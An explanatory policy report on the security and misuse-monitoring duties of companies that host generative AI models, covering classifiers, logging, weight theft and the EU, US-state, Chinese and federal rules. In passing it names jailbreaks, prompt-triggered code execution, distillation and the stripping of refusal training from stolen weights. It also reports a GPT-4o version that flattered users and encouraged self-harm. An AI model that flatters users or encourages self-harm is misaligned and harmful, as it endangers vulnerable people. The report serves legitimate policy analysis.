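# Security duties of companies that host generative AI models: protecting the systems, watching for misuse and proving compliance

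## What a hosted generative model is and what its operator has to protect

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, computer code or other content in response to a request. Its developer starts with a network of simple calculations, runs a very large body of data through it, and adjusts the numbers in the network, called weights, until the output is good. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of what that money buys ends up in the weights, which are stored in a file. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect model weights, estimated that this file takes up terabytes for the most capable models. But anyone who copies it and has enough computing power can run the model.

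A hosted model is one whose weights stay on a company's machines while the company sells use of the model over a network. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download. Customers reach a hosted model through a chatbot or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send it requests. The operator is the company that runs the service and controls access to it, whether or not it trained the model.

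Laws, contracts and voluntary codes place security duties on operators because other people want both the model an operator holds and what that model can do, which some customers will use to cause harm. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, against the operator's rules. A safeguard is any measure that stops or hinders misuse through the service.

### The path of a request

An insurance company might write software that sends customers' letters to a hosted model and gets summaries back. The insurer has an account with the operator and a key, a long secret string that its software attaches to every request. The sample requests in *Data retention*, from the manual for Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, include such a key. The service accepts requests from anyone who holds the key as if they came from the insurer, so the key is worth stealing. RAND lists exposed credentials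 and social engineering (talking staff into giving access away) among the ways attackers get in. The operator issues the key and can cancel it, but the customer has to store it safely. AWS's *Data protection* makes the customer responsible for an account's security settings, and recommends a second login factor and giving each user only the permissions their job requires.

The request first reaches a gateway, a server that checks the key, counts requests and applies the account's settings. On Bedrock, a request for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returns an error if the customer has not agreed to let AWS store and review its prompts. The gateway is also the natural place for a rate limit. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires developers who offer an API to control attacks that come through it, and gives rate limiting as its example, since reverse engineering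 a model takes many requests. The operator controls the gateway, and its own mistakes are a large part of the risk here. RAND lists misconfiguration among the ways to bypass a security system altogether.

The input check comes next. It is usually a classifier, a program that labels a request or an answer as harmful or harmless. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the classifier as an algorithm that assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. Microsoft, which hosts models in its Azure cloud, runs such checks on prompts and answers in real time and filters them by set thresholds. The operator controls the check but not the prompts customers send through it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. Bengio and colleagues report that many current models resist most known types of jailbreak, but that people keep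 finding new ones.

The request then reaches the model, whose weights the operator has to protect. The operator cannot lock the weights away, because every request needs them. RAND notes that customers expect commercial models to be online all the time, which limits how far anyone can isolate them. It identified 38 ways to get at weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribery to an armed break-in, and defined five security levels based on which attackers can carry out which attacks. One of the 38, which RAND calls prompt-triggered code execution, uses an input to the model to make the machine run the attacker's commands. Whoever runs the machines controls this step. Developers also build a safeguard into the model by training it to refuse harmful requests.

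Before the answer is sent, an output check examines it, usually with the same kind of classifier. If Bedrock detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, whether the customer sent it or the model made it, AWS may block the request and report it to the authorities. The operator controls this step too. Tampering with the checking program is a greater concern than a clever prompt, because someone who could edit the program's code could switch the check off for every customer at once without touching the weights.

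Last, the operator may store requests and answers in a log. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models, because some misuse, such as an espionage campaign, becomes visible only across many requests. But the log also contains users' letters, source code and business plans, so the operator has to protect it from theft. Anthropic says that none of its staff can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled path, for instance after an automated system has flagged something, and a second log, which the reviewers cannot alter, records each access.

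### Which company is the operator

The insurer in this example dealt with one company, but three often share the work: a developer that trained the model, a cloud company that runs it, and a business customer that builds a product on it. Under the UK code, a firm can be a "Developer", a "System Operator" or both. System Operators include any organisation that deploys a model within its own infrastructure, which may cover a firm that only builds on someone else's model. A narrower definition of operator is more useful for the duties discussed here, and it depends mostly on whose machines hold the weights and who can read the log.

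When the insurer buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic is both developer and operator. When it uses Anthropic's model through Bedrock, AWS is the operator. AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and runs. Developers cannot enter those accounts, so they cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts and answers. Microsoft is likewise the operator of the OpenAI models it hosts, and OpenAI has no access to the prompts. If flagged material needs human review, an authorised Microsoft employee does it.

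Customers can't reliably tell from the brand on the invoice which firm keeps their data. Anthropic also sells Claude Platform on AWS, where it handles stored data under the same controls as on its own API. Two customers can therefore use the same model through the same cloud company but have different firms keeping their logs.

The developer stays involved when a cloud company runs its model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models whose abilities, in the company's judgement, require extra safeguards, and applies its storage and access rules to them on every platform that offers them. For example, according to the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS by default stores all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. AWS staff may also review whatever a classifier flags, because Anthropic made that review a condition.

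This division can change. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, an earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* said customers had to let AWS share their data with the developer before they could use the model. AWS now treats that setting as legacy, shares no content with developers and reviews flagged conversations itself. The documented responsibility for that review therefore changed within months. Anyone who has to meet a monitoring duty, or judge whether a company meets one, needs the terms currently in force rather than those from launch.

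Although the business customer is not an operator in the narrow sense, AWS holds it responsible for what it and its end users put into the model and for what comes out. If the insurer opens a chatbot to the public, AWS may see only one account with heavy traffic. When AWS's systems find a possible violation, AWS emails the address on that account and may suspend the customer if it does not reply. Only the insurer can find out which of its users typed the offending request.

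### Theft and misuse

The duties address two dangers that call for different defences. The first is that someone takes or alters the model's weights, the code around them or the customers' data. Insiders as well as outsiders can do this. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a 2024 case in which US federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking trade secrets about AI and passing them to two firms in China. To guard against insiders, an operator needs to limit who can open which files and what can leave the network.

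The second danger is misuse by customers, who don't need to break in. A swindler can open an account, pay the bill and ask the model for a thousand letters to pensioners, each posing as the pensioner's bank. Toner (2026), in testimony for the US Senate Judiciary Committee, names scams among the common types of misuse, along with cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material. Even perfect protection against theft would not stop the swindler. An encrypted connection would still deliver the request, a second login factor would only confirm that the account is the swindler's, and the letters would go out without anyone stealing the weights. To stop them, the operator has to look at what customers ask for or who the customers are. Toner points out that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

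Strong protection against theft does not prevent misuse, but theft of the weights also defeats the operator's protection against misuse. The account, the gateway, the two checks and the log are programs and records on the operator's machines, separate from the weights, and they work because every request has to pass through them. A thief who copies the weights leaves them all behind. The copied model still has its training to refuse, but Bengio and colleagues warn that anyone who holds the weights can remove that too. According to RAND, unrestricted and unmonitored use then requires only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the plan of the network. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a US cent for about 750 words. An attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

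The number of known thefts of model weights depends on what counts as theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. RAND, writing earlier, counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, referring to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. These low counts are weak evidence that theft is rare, because careful thieves have reason to keep quiet, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

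Distillation falls between theft and misuse. It means training one model on the answers of another, which copies some of the second model's abilities without taking its weights. In September 2026, according to MeriTalk, three US agencies (CISA, the NSA and the FBI) warned that six China-based companies had drawn billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, from US models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The result resembles theft, and RAND lists distillation among its 38 attacks on weights. But distillation uses requests that the service answers through its API, so locking the server room doesn't prevent it. An operator has to look for it in the accounts and logs, as it does for misuse.

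### Why released weights fall outside these duties

InfoQ (2026) reported that in June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 became available, Anthropic asked AWS to cut off all users' access to both models, citing a US government export control directive. Anthropic could follow the order because customers had access to the models but no copies of them. *Covered Models* lists Fable 5 as generally available in November 2026, so access could also be restored.

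*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer who hosts a model can do after release, which is to monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can ship filters with the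 weights, but users can easily disable them.

Once a model is public, there is also no reason to protect it against theft. RAND excludes public models from its study because, it says, securing particular copies of them no longer has any value. Websites that distribute models can still take one down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, though not a determined one who finds another copy. But only the website can take that step. The developer has no secret left to guard and no log to read, so duties to do these things would not apply. How much the duties on hosted models can achieve if downloadable models come close to them in ability is a separate question.

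A cloud company that runs published weights as a service is a middle case. It has accounts, a gateway and, if it wants one, a log, and it is like any other operator with respect to its customers' data and conduct. But a customer it turns away can download the same model and run it themselves. AWS seems to draw roughly this distinction. On Bedrock, it stores flagged traffic for OpenAI's models for up to 30 days, except for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

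## Which security duties are already in force

The main binding rules in force in December 2026 are Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and China's interim measures on generative AI. New York and Illinois have passed laws that closely resemble California's and take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has so far relied on a voluntary scheme.

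Outside China, these laws place their duties on the company that developed a model, which may not be the operator. For Claude on Bedrock, for example, the AI-specific duties fall on Anthropic rather than AWS. An operator therefore has to work out whether it counts as the developer of each model it runs.

### The European Union

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", the act's term for models so capable that their failure or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications), and the European Commission can add models below that line. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market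 under its own name. Selling API access counts as putting a model on the market, so a US company with European customers has to comply even if the model's weights never leave the United States.

Article 55 requires a provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The act does not define "adequate". A provider that rents its machines from a cloud company must also make sure that the cloud company's buildings are secure. In practice it will have to do this through the contract, because it cannot post its own guards there.

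The article's other duties cover misuse. Providers must test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development, sale or use. A model helping someone build a weapon would be such a risk. The article does not require providers to monitor their customers.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these short phrases into detailed commitments. Signing is optional, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the act, notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign must show by other means that its protection is adequate.

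The security commitment is in the code's Safety and Security chapter. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it covers cyber security, physical security and insider risks throughout the model's lifecycle. It aims to prevent theft and unauthorised access or release. A company that signs must write down a security goal stating which attackers its measures should stop. These must include at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The commitment ends once the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, because a thief would gain little by stealing it when a better model can be downloaded.

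Under the chapter, companies should address four misuse risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model. Its examples of possible measures include monitoring and filtering requests and answers, and limiting some functions to vetted users. The company chooses which of these suit its model.

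The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, require access to a model or order a recall. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

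A cloud company that only hosts other companies' models has no duties under Article 55, but general EU law still applies. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires cloud providers to protect their systems and the physical environment around them. The General Data Protection Regulation requires anyone who handles personal data to secure it in proportion to the risk, and logs of customers' prompts usually contain personal data.

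### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes later training, such as fine-tuning. Smaller companies that pass the training threshold have some duties to publish information and report incidents, but the act's penalty clause applies only to large developers.

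A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe the company's practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The act sets no minimum level of protection and has no separate requirement for physical security, but the state can enforce the standard that the company sets for itself.

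Suppose a company promises in its framework that two people will approve every copy of the weights, and an engineer makes a copy with only one approval. The company has broken its own framework, and California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A competitor that never made the promise could allow the same copy without breaking the law. This gives companies some reason to promise little, but publishing the frameworks also gives them a reason to promise more, because customers and journalists can compare them. Those comparisons may be incomplete, since the act lets a company redact details to protect its security or trade secrets. The company must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

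The act does not define "unreleased", which leaves some doubt about whether the duty covers hosted models. It probably does, because the security provision concerns unreleased weights rather than unreleased models, and customers of a hosted model never receive its weights. This reading is also more practical, since the weights behind a paid service are the ones a thief would most want. One could argue instead that offering a model through an API releases it and ends the duty, because the act elsewhere requires developers to publish a "release date" even for models that customers can only reach over a network. The same doubt does not arise under the EU code, where the commitment runs until the weights are public or deleted.

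The act deals with misuse only where it could cause a catastrophe. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a hacker directs the model step by step would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, however large the damage. Using a model to write a thousand scam letters to pensioners would also seem to fall outside it.

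If a risk does qualify, the developer has to describe how it reduces that risk, and may choose monitoring or any other method. When it launches a model, it also has to publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The act does not require the developer to check whether customers respect those restrictions.

The act's reporting rules cover theft of weights just as narrowly. Theft counts as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days, only if it results in death or injury. A developer would not have to report under this act if a spy copied the weights and did nothing visible with them.

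The law has applied since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### New York and Illinois

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the original version defined large developers by their use of computing power, while the amended version defines them by revenue. As in California, a large developer must publish a framework, which must explain its cybersecurity practices,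 according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The most important difference may be who writes the detailed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act gives broad rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. The department could therefore require more specific security measures than the act does, without new legislation. The state's Attorney General can also enforce parts of the act. When Hochul signed the first version, her office announced that a first violation could cost a company as much as $1 million, and later ones as much as $3 million.

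Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its wording on unreleased weights. Like California's act, it has no separate rule on physical security and no duty to monitor customers.

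The Illinois law's duties take effect in stages. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The state accepts the statement without assessing the model, so filing is more like registering a business than passing a safety check. From 1 January 2028, large developers must also publish and follow a framework that covers the security of model weights, and undergo yearly independent audits. Penalties for breaking the main duties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

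The training threshold may leave many leading models outside the state laws. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, which the state laws also count, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter replied that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, may still be above the threshold.

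If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer because of its largest models, but the law does not require its framework to cover the others. The EU presumption starts at a tenth of that amount of training, so it covers more of them. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but its recommendations do not change the law.

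### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since 15 August 2023. They cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not those that only develop or use it internally. They define a provider as anyone who supplies the service, including through an API, whether or not they trained the model. This definition is closer to this report's definition of an operator than any in the EU or US laws.

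Under Article 14, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must warn them, restrict what they can do, or suspend or end their access. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. If the model has produced illegal content, the provider must stop producing and spreading it, correct the model, and report that as well.

The article applies once a provider discovers something, but it does not specify how actively the provider must look. Technical standards fill that gap. In February 2024 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards issued a document, TC260-003, under which providers should check users' inputs with keyword lists or classifiers. They should also suspend the service for a user who enters illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in one day. A national standard on the security of generative AI services,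 GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally only a recommended standard, but it gives providers and the authorities a common basis for the security assessment that providers must pass if their services can influence public opinion.

The Chinese rules combine crime prevention with censorship. They prohibit content that promotes terrorism or violence, and also content that incites the overthrow of the state or damages its image. A provider that follows them will act against political dissidents as well as fraudsters, so the rules are a poor template for countries that protect political speech.

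The measures also require providers to protect users' inputs and usage records. They have no specific rule on model weights or buildings, and leave the security of systems to China's general laws on cybersecurity and data. Penalties also come mainly from those laws. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or order the provider to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

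### Federal policy in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which mostly concerns the defence of the government's own systems, on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the latest in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity. An executive order directs government agencies and cannot by itself create a duty for private companies, as a statute can.

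For developers, the order sets up a review before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is one. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order requires agencies to include protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk when they receive this access. It does not set a security standard for the developer's own model weights.

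Critics say the administration's framework amounts to licensing in practice, although section 3(c) of the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Their argument depends on what a company risks by not taking part. The test is classified, so a developer cannot determine on its own whether its model qualifies. The government can also put pressure on companies in other ways, as it did in the same month with its export-control letter to Anthropic. A developer that has seen a competitor lose access to its customers may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

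Unlike releasing a product without a required licence, ignoring this framework is legal. The order also gives agencies no power to forbid a release after the 30 days. Whether the framework works like a licence therefore depends on how the government treats companies that decline to follow it.

Section 4 of the order requires the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. It does not require operators to find these people.

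Congress may replace parts of this arrangement with binding rules. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 18 September 2026, contains mandatory requirements. Four days earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft under negotiation in the Senate that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block models it considers unsafe, and override state AI laws. Neither proposal binds operators unless it becomes law. But an override could remove the duties in California, New York and Illinois, so the negotiations matter to companies that build their compliance programmes around those duties.

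### Voluntary codes

The G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. It is broader than most of the laws but carries no penalties. Under its second principle, developers should look for patterns of misuse after release and deal with them. Under its sixth, they should have robust controls for physical security, cybersecurity and insider threats, including protection for model weights and servers.

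The UK government's January 2025 code of practice on AI cyber security asks developers and system operators to secure their infrastructure and to log what users do, mainly so they can investigate security incidents. Either code can become binding if a customer writes it into a contract.

### Protecting weights and watching customers

The EU and all three US states have passed laws on securing model weights, though New York's and Illinois' rules have not yet taken effect. Only the EU's AI Act also names physical infrastructure. Among these laws, only China's measures expressly require a company to act against users who break the law. The European and American laws require developers to deal with the most serious risks of misuse but let them choose how. Ordinary fraud mostly falls below these laws' thresholds.

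US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but the same statute states that they do not have to monitor their users or search for it. A service that doesn't check for such material will therefore have less to report than one that does.

Most monitoring of customers on European and American services comes from companies' own rules and contracts. For example, Anthropic requires AWS to review flagged traffic for Anthropic's most capable models. California's law can make such rules legally binding. If a large developer's framework lists monitoring as a measure against catastrophic risk, the developer violates the law if it stops that monitoring while the framework still lists it, even though the law didn't require the developer to include monitoring.

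The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Text | Who has the duty | Security of systems and weights | Physical security | Misuse by customers | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | "Adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Yes, same standard | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; no express duty to monitor | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
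| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Providers that sign | Adequate protection through the model's lifecycle, against attackers named in a security goal | Yes | Monitoring and filtering among the suggested measures | Published July 2025 | None of its own; helps to show compliance with the AI Act |
| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow own practices to secure "unreleased model weights" | Not named | Mitigate catastrophic risks; no duty to monitor | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
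| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Large frontier developers, defined by revenue | Publish a framework that explains cybersecurity practices | Depends on the framework and future rules | Mitigate catastrophic risks | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | As in California | Not named | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
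| China, interim measures | Companies that offer generative AI to the public, including through an API | Protect users' inputs and records; general cybersecurity law covers the rest | Not named | Act against users' illegal activity, keep records and report it | 15 August 2023 | Set mainly by other laws; can include suspension of the service |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Government agencies; developers may take part | No standard for developers' own systems | None for developers | Priority for prosecuting offenders | 2 June 2026 | None for developers |
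| G7 code of conduct | Developers that choose to follow it | Robust controls, including against insiders | Yes | Look for patterns of misuse | October 2023 | None |
| UK code of practice | Developers and system operators that choose to follow it | Secure the infrastructure | Part of securing the infrastructure | Log users' actions | January 2025 | None |

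## Deciding what "highest achievable" demands

None of the main laws in force requires operators to provide the "highest achievable" security. A contract, a licence or a later statute could use the phrase, but it would not tell operators how much money and time they must spend. With enough money and several years, an operator could move its model weights to a guarded, purpose-built site with no internet connection. Under a duty worded this way, it would be unclear whether an operator that has not yet done so is already in breach.

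Courts and safety regulators have usually applied demanding duties by weighing cost against risk or by comparing a company with its peers. Security researchers tend to start with what an attacker could do. A workable test needs to draw on both approaches.

### Five ways to word the duty

An operator with a duty of "reasonable" security must take the precautions a careful company would. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* explains that most US liability for accidental harm works this way. Under a test the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. What other companies do is evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the matter. In 1932 Hand held the owner of two tugboats liable for lost cargo because the tugs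 had no working radios to pick up storm warnings, even though the industry had no general custom of carrying them.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, cites trade secret law as proof that a duty to take "reasonable measures" can guide security without rigid technical rules. But it also cites research showing that companies invest less in security when the rules are ambiguous, which is a reason to avoid such open-ended wording. The EU's word, "adequate", is just as open-ended until someone specifies what the protection should be adequate against. Companies that sign the EU code have to specify this themselves by naming the attackers they mean to stop.

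Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies that handle personal data to take account of the "state of the art". An operator therefore has to know the best techniques available and be able to explain why it left one out. Cost can be a good reason, because the article also lists a measure's cost and the risk to people as factors to consider.

British safety law often requires companies to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that the mine's owner could leave the risk in place only by proving that the money, time and trouble of averting it were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents. As a rough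 guide, British regulators have used ratios of cost to benefit from about two to ten, with higher ratios for greater risks.

Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act requires the maximum "achievable" reduction in toxic emissions. It is the closest of the five to "highest achievable", and it includes a method for determining what is achievable.

Under an absolute duty, only the result matters. In 1955 the House of Lords applied one to a factory where a grinding wheel had injured a worker. The law required secure fencing around dangerous machinery, and the factory was liable even if full fencing would have made the wheel useless. The Tech Policy Press article proposes a similar duty for advanced AI by having courts treat it as "ultrahazardous". In US law, a company that engages in an ultrahazardous activity is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was.

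An example of a costly control, with invented figures, makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an operator could install hardware that limits how much data leaves the machines holding its model's weights. Answers are short and the weights file is enormous, so a tight limit would let answers out but make the file very slow to copy. The hardware would cost $75 million a year, including lost business, and would cut the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 1%. If a theft would do $2.5 billion of harm in total, counting everyone affected, the hardware would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year.

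| Wording | What the operator must show | Must it install the hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable" or "adequate" | It took the precautions a careful company would take | Probably not, since $75 million is more than $50 million |
| "State of the art" (GDPR, Article 32) | It considered the best available techniques and chose measures that fit the risk | Only if the hardware is available and proven, and the operator has no good reason, such as cost, to leave it out |
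| "As low as reasonably practicable" | The cost of any measure it left out was grossly disproportionate to the risk | Probably yes, since the cost is only 1.5 times the harm prevented |
| "Maximum achievable" (Clean Air Act, section 112) | It meets the limit that a regulator derived from the best performers | Yes, whatever the cost, if enough of the best performers have it; otherwise the regulator decides, and considers cost |
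| Absolute duty | Nobody stole the weights | Installing it is no defence if a theft happens anyway |

The answers depend heavily on the estimate of harm. If a stolen model could do $25 billion of damage, the same hardware would prevent $500 million of harm a year, and even a duty of reasonable care would require it. Two parties who disagree about how much damage a stolen model could do will therefore disagree about what is reasonable, and replacing "reasonable" with another adjective will do little to resolve their disagreement.

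The burden of proof matters too, because nobody can say with confidence whether the yearly chance of theft is 3% or 0.3%. Under *Edwards* the operator has to overcome that uncertainty, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the injured party would have to.

### Working the Clean Air Act method through

Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990 because the earlier version, which required regulators to work out a safe level for each pollutant, had produced very few limits. Under the new version, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) groups plants by industry and bases limits on what the best of them already achieve. For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. If the industry has fewer than 30 plants, the EPA uses the average of the best five. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant.

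The EPA does not consider cost when setting these minimums. A plant cannot argue that matching the leaders would be too expensive, because the leaders have shown that it is possible. The EPA considers cost only afterwards, when it decides whether to demand more than the minimum.

A regulator that tried this with hosted models would first have to decide what to measure. It can measure the mercury a chimney emits, but an operator's security has no comparable output, and a year without a known theft is little proof that its security is good. When the EPA cannot practicably measure pollution, the act lets it prescribe equipment or working practices instead of a numerical limit. For AI, the equivalent would be a list of security controls.

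Suppose five companies lead the field. All five record every access to the weights, and three require two people to approve each copy. Only the company with the best overall security has hardware that limits outgoing data, and none keeps its weights on a completely isolated network. Controls that a company either has or lacks are awkward to average, so the regulator might look at the typical company, as the EPA has sometimes done by using a median. A control would then be part of the minimum if at least three of the five companies had it.

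Existing operators would have to keep access records and require two approvals, but they would not need the outgoing data limit. A new operator would need that limit because it has to match the best existing operator. No operator would need an isolated network unless the regulator went beyond the minimum and found the cost acceptable.

The rule for small industries, which bases the minimum on the best five performers, would demand little here. In an industry of 29 plants, the best five are the top 17%, and most plants have to improve to match them, but in an industry of five, the minimum is whatever the typical company already does. Applying the 12% rule to five companies would be stricter, since 12% of five is less than one company and the regulator would have to look at the single best. A regulator that wants "highest achievable" to require improvement in such a small industry should therefore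 use the Clean Air Act's rule for new plants and apply it to all operators.

Even the best company's security may be too weak. Pollution limits work reasonably well without reference to a threat, because every tonne of mercury that a plant captures reduces what people breathe. Theft of weights is closer to all or nothing, because a company whose defences fail late in an attack still loses the whole file. A spy agency that wants a leading model can also choose the company that protects its model least, so if the five models are about equally capable, the weakest security among the five companies matters more than the average.

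The companies may also all stop improving security at the same point, for the same commercial reason. A company loses money if a competitor copies its model, so it will spend to prevent that. But it bears only part of the harm if a hostile state uses the copy in a cyberattack on hospitals. Careful, profit-seeking companies could therefore settle on a level of security that suits them all but leaves the public exposed.

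Congress anticipated a version of this problem. It requires the EPA to assess the remaining risk eight years after setting a limit based on the best performers, and to tighten the limit if the public still lacks an ample margin of safety. Eight years would be far too long for hosted models, but a second check against the actual danger should also apply to them. For theft, that means checking whether the defences would stop the people who might try to steal the weights.

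### Measuring security against the attacker

RAND built its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for this purpose. It sorted attackers into five categories by the people, time, money and prior access they can put into one operation, and each level should stop the attackers in the matching category. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, kept the same categories, so the definitions below are still in use.

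| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Standard commercial security products, a second login factor, access only where a job requires it |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own hacking tools | The same basics everywhere, without gaps; weights only on servers; outside security tests |
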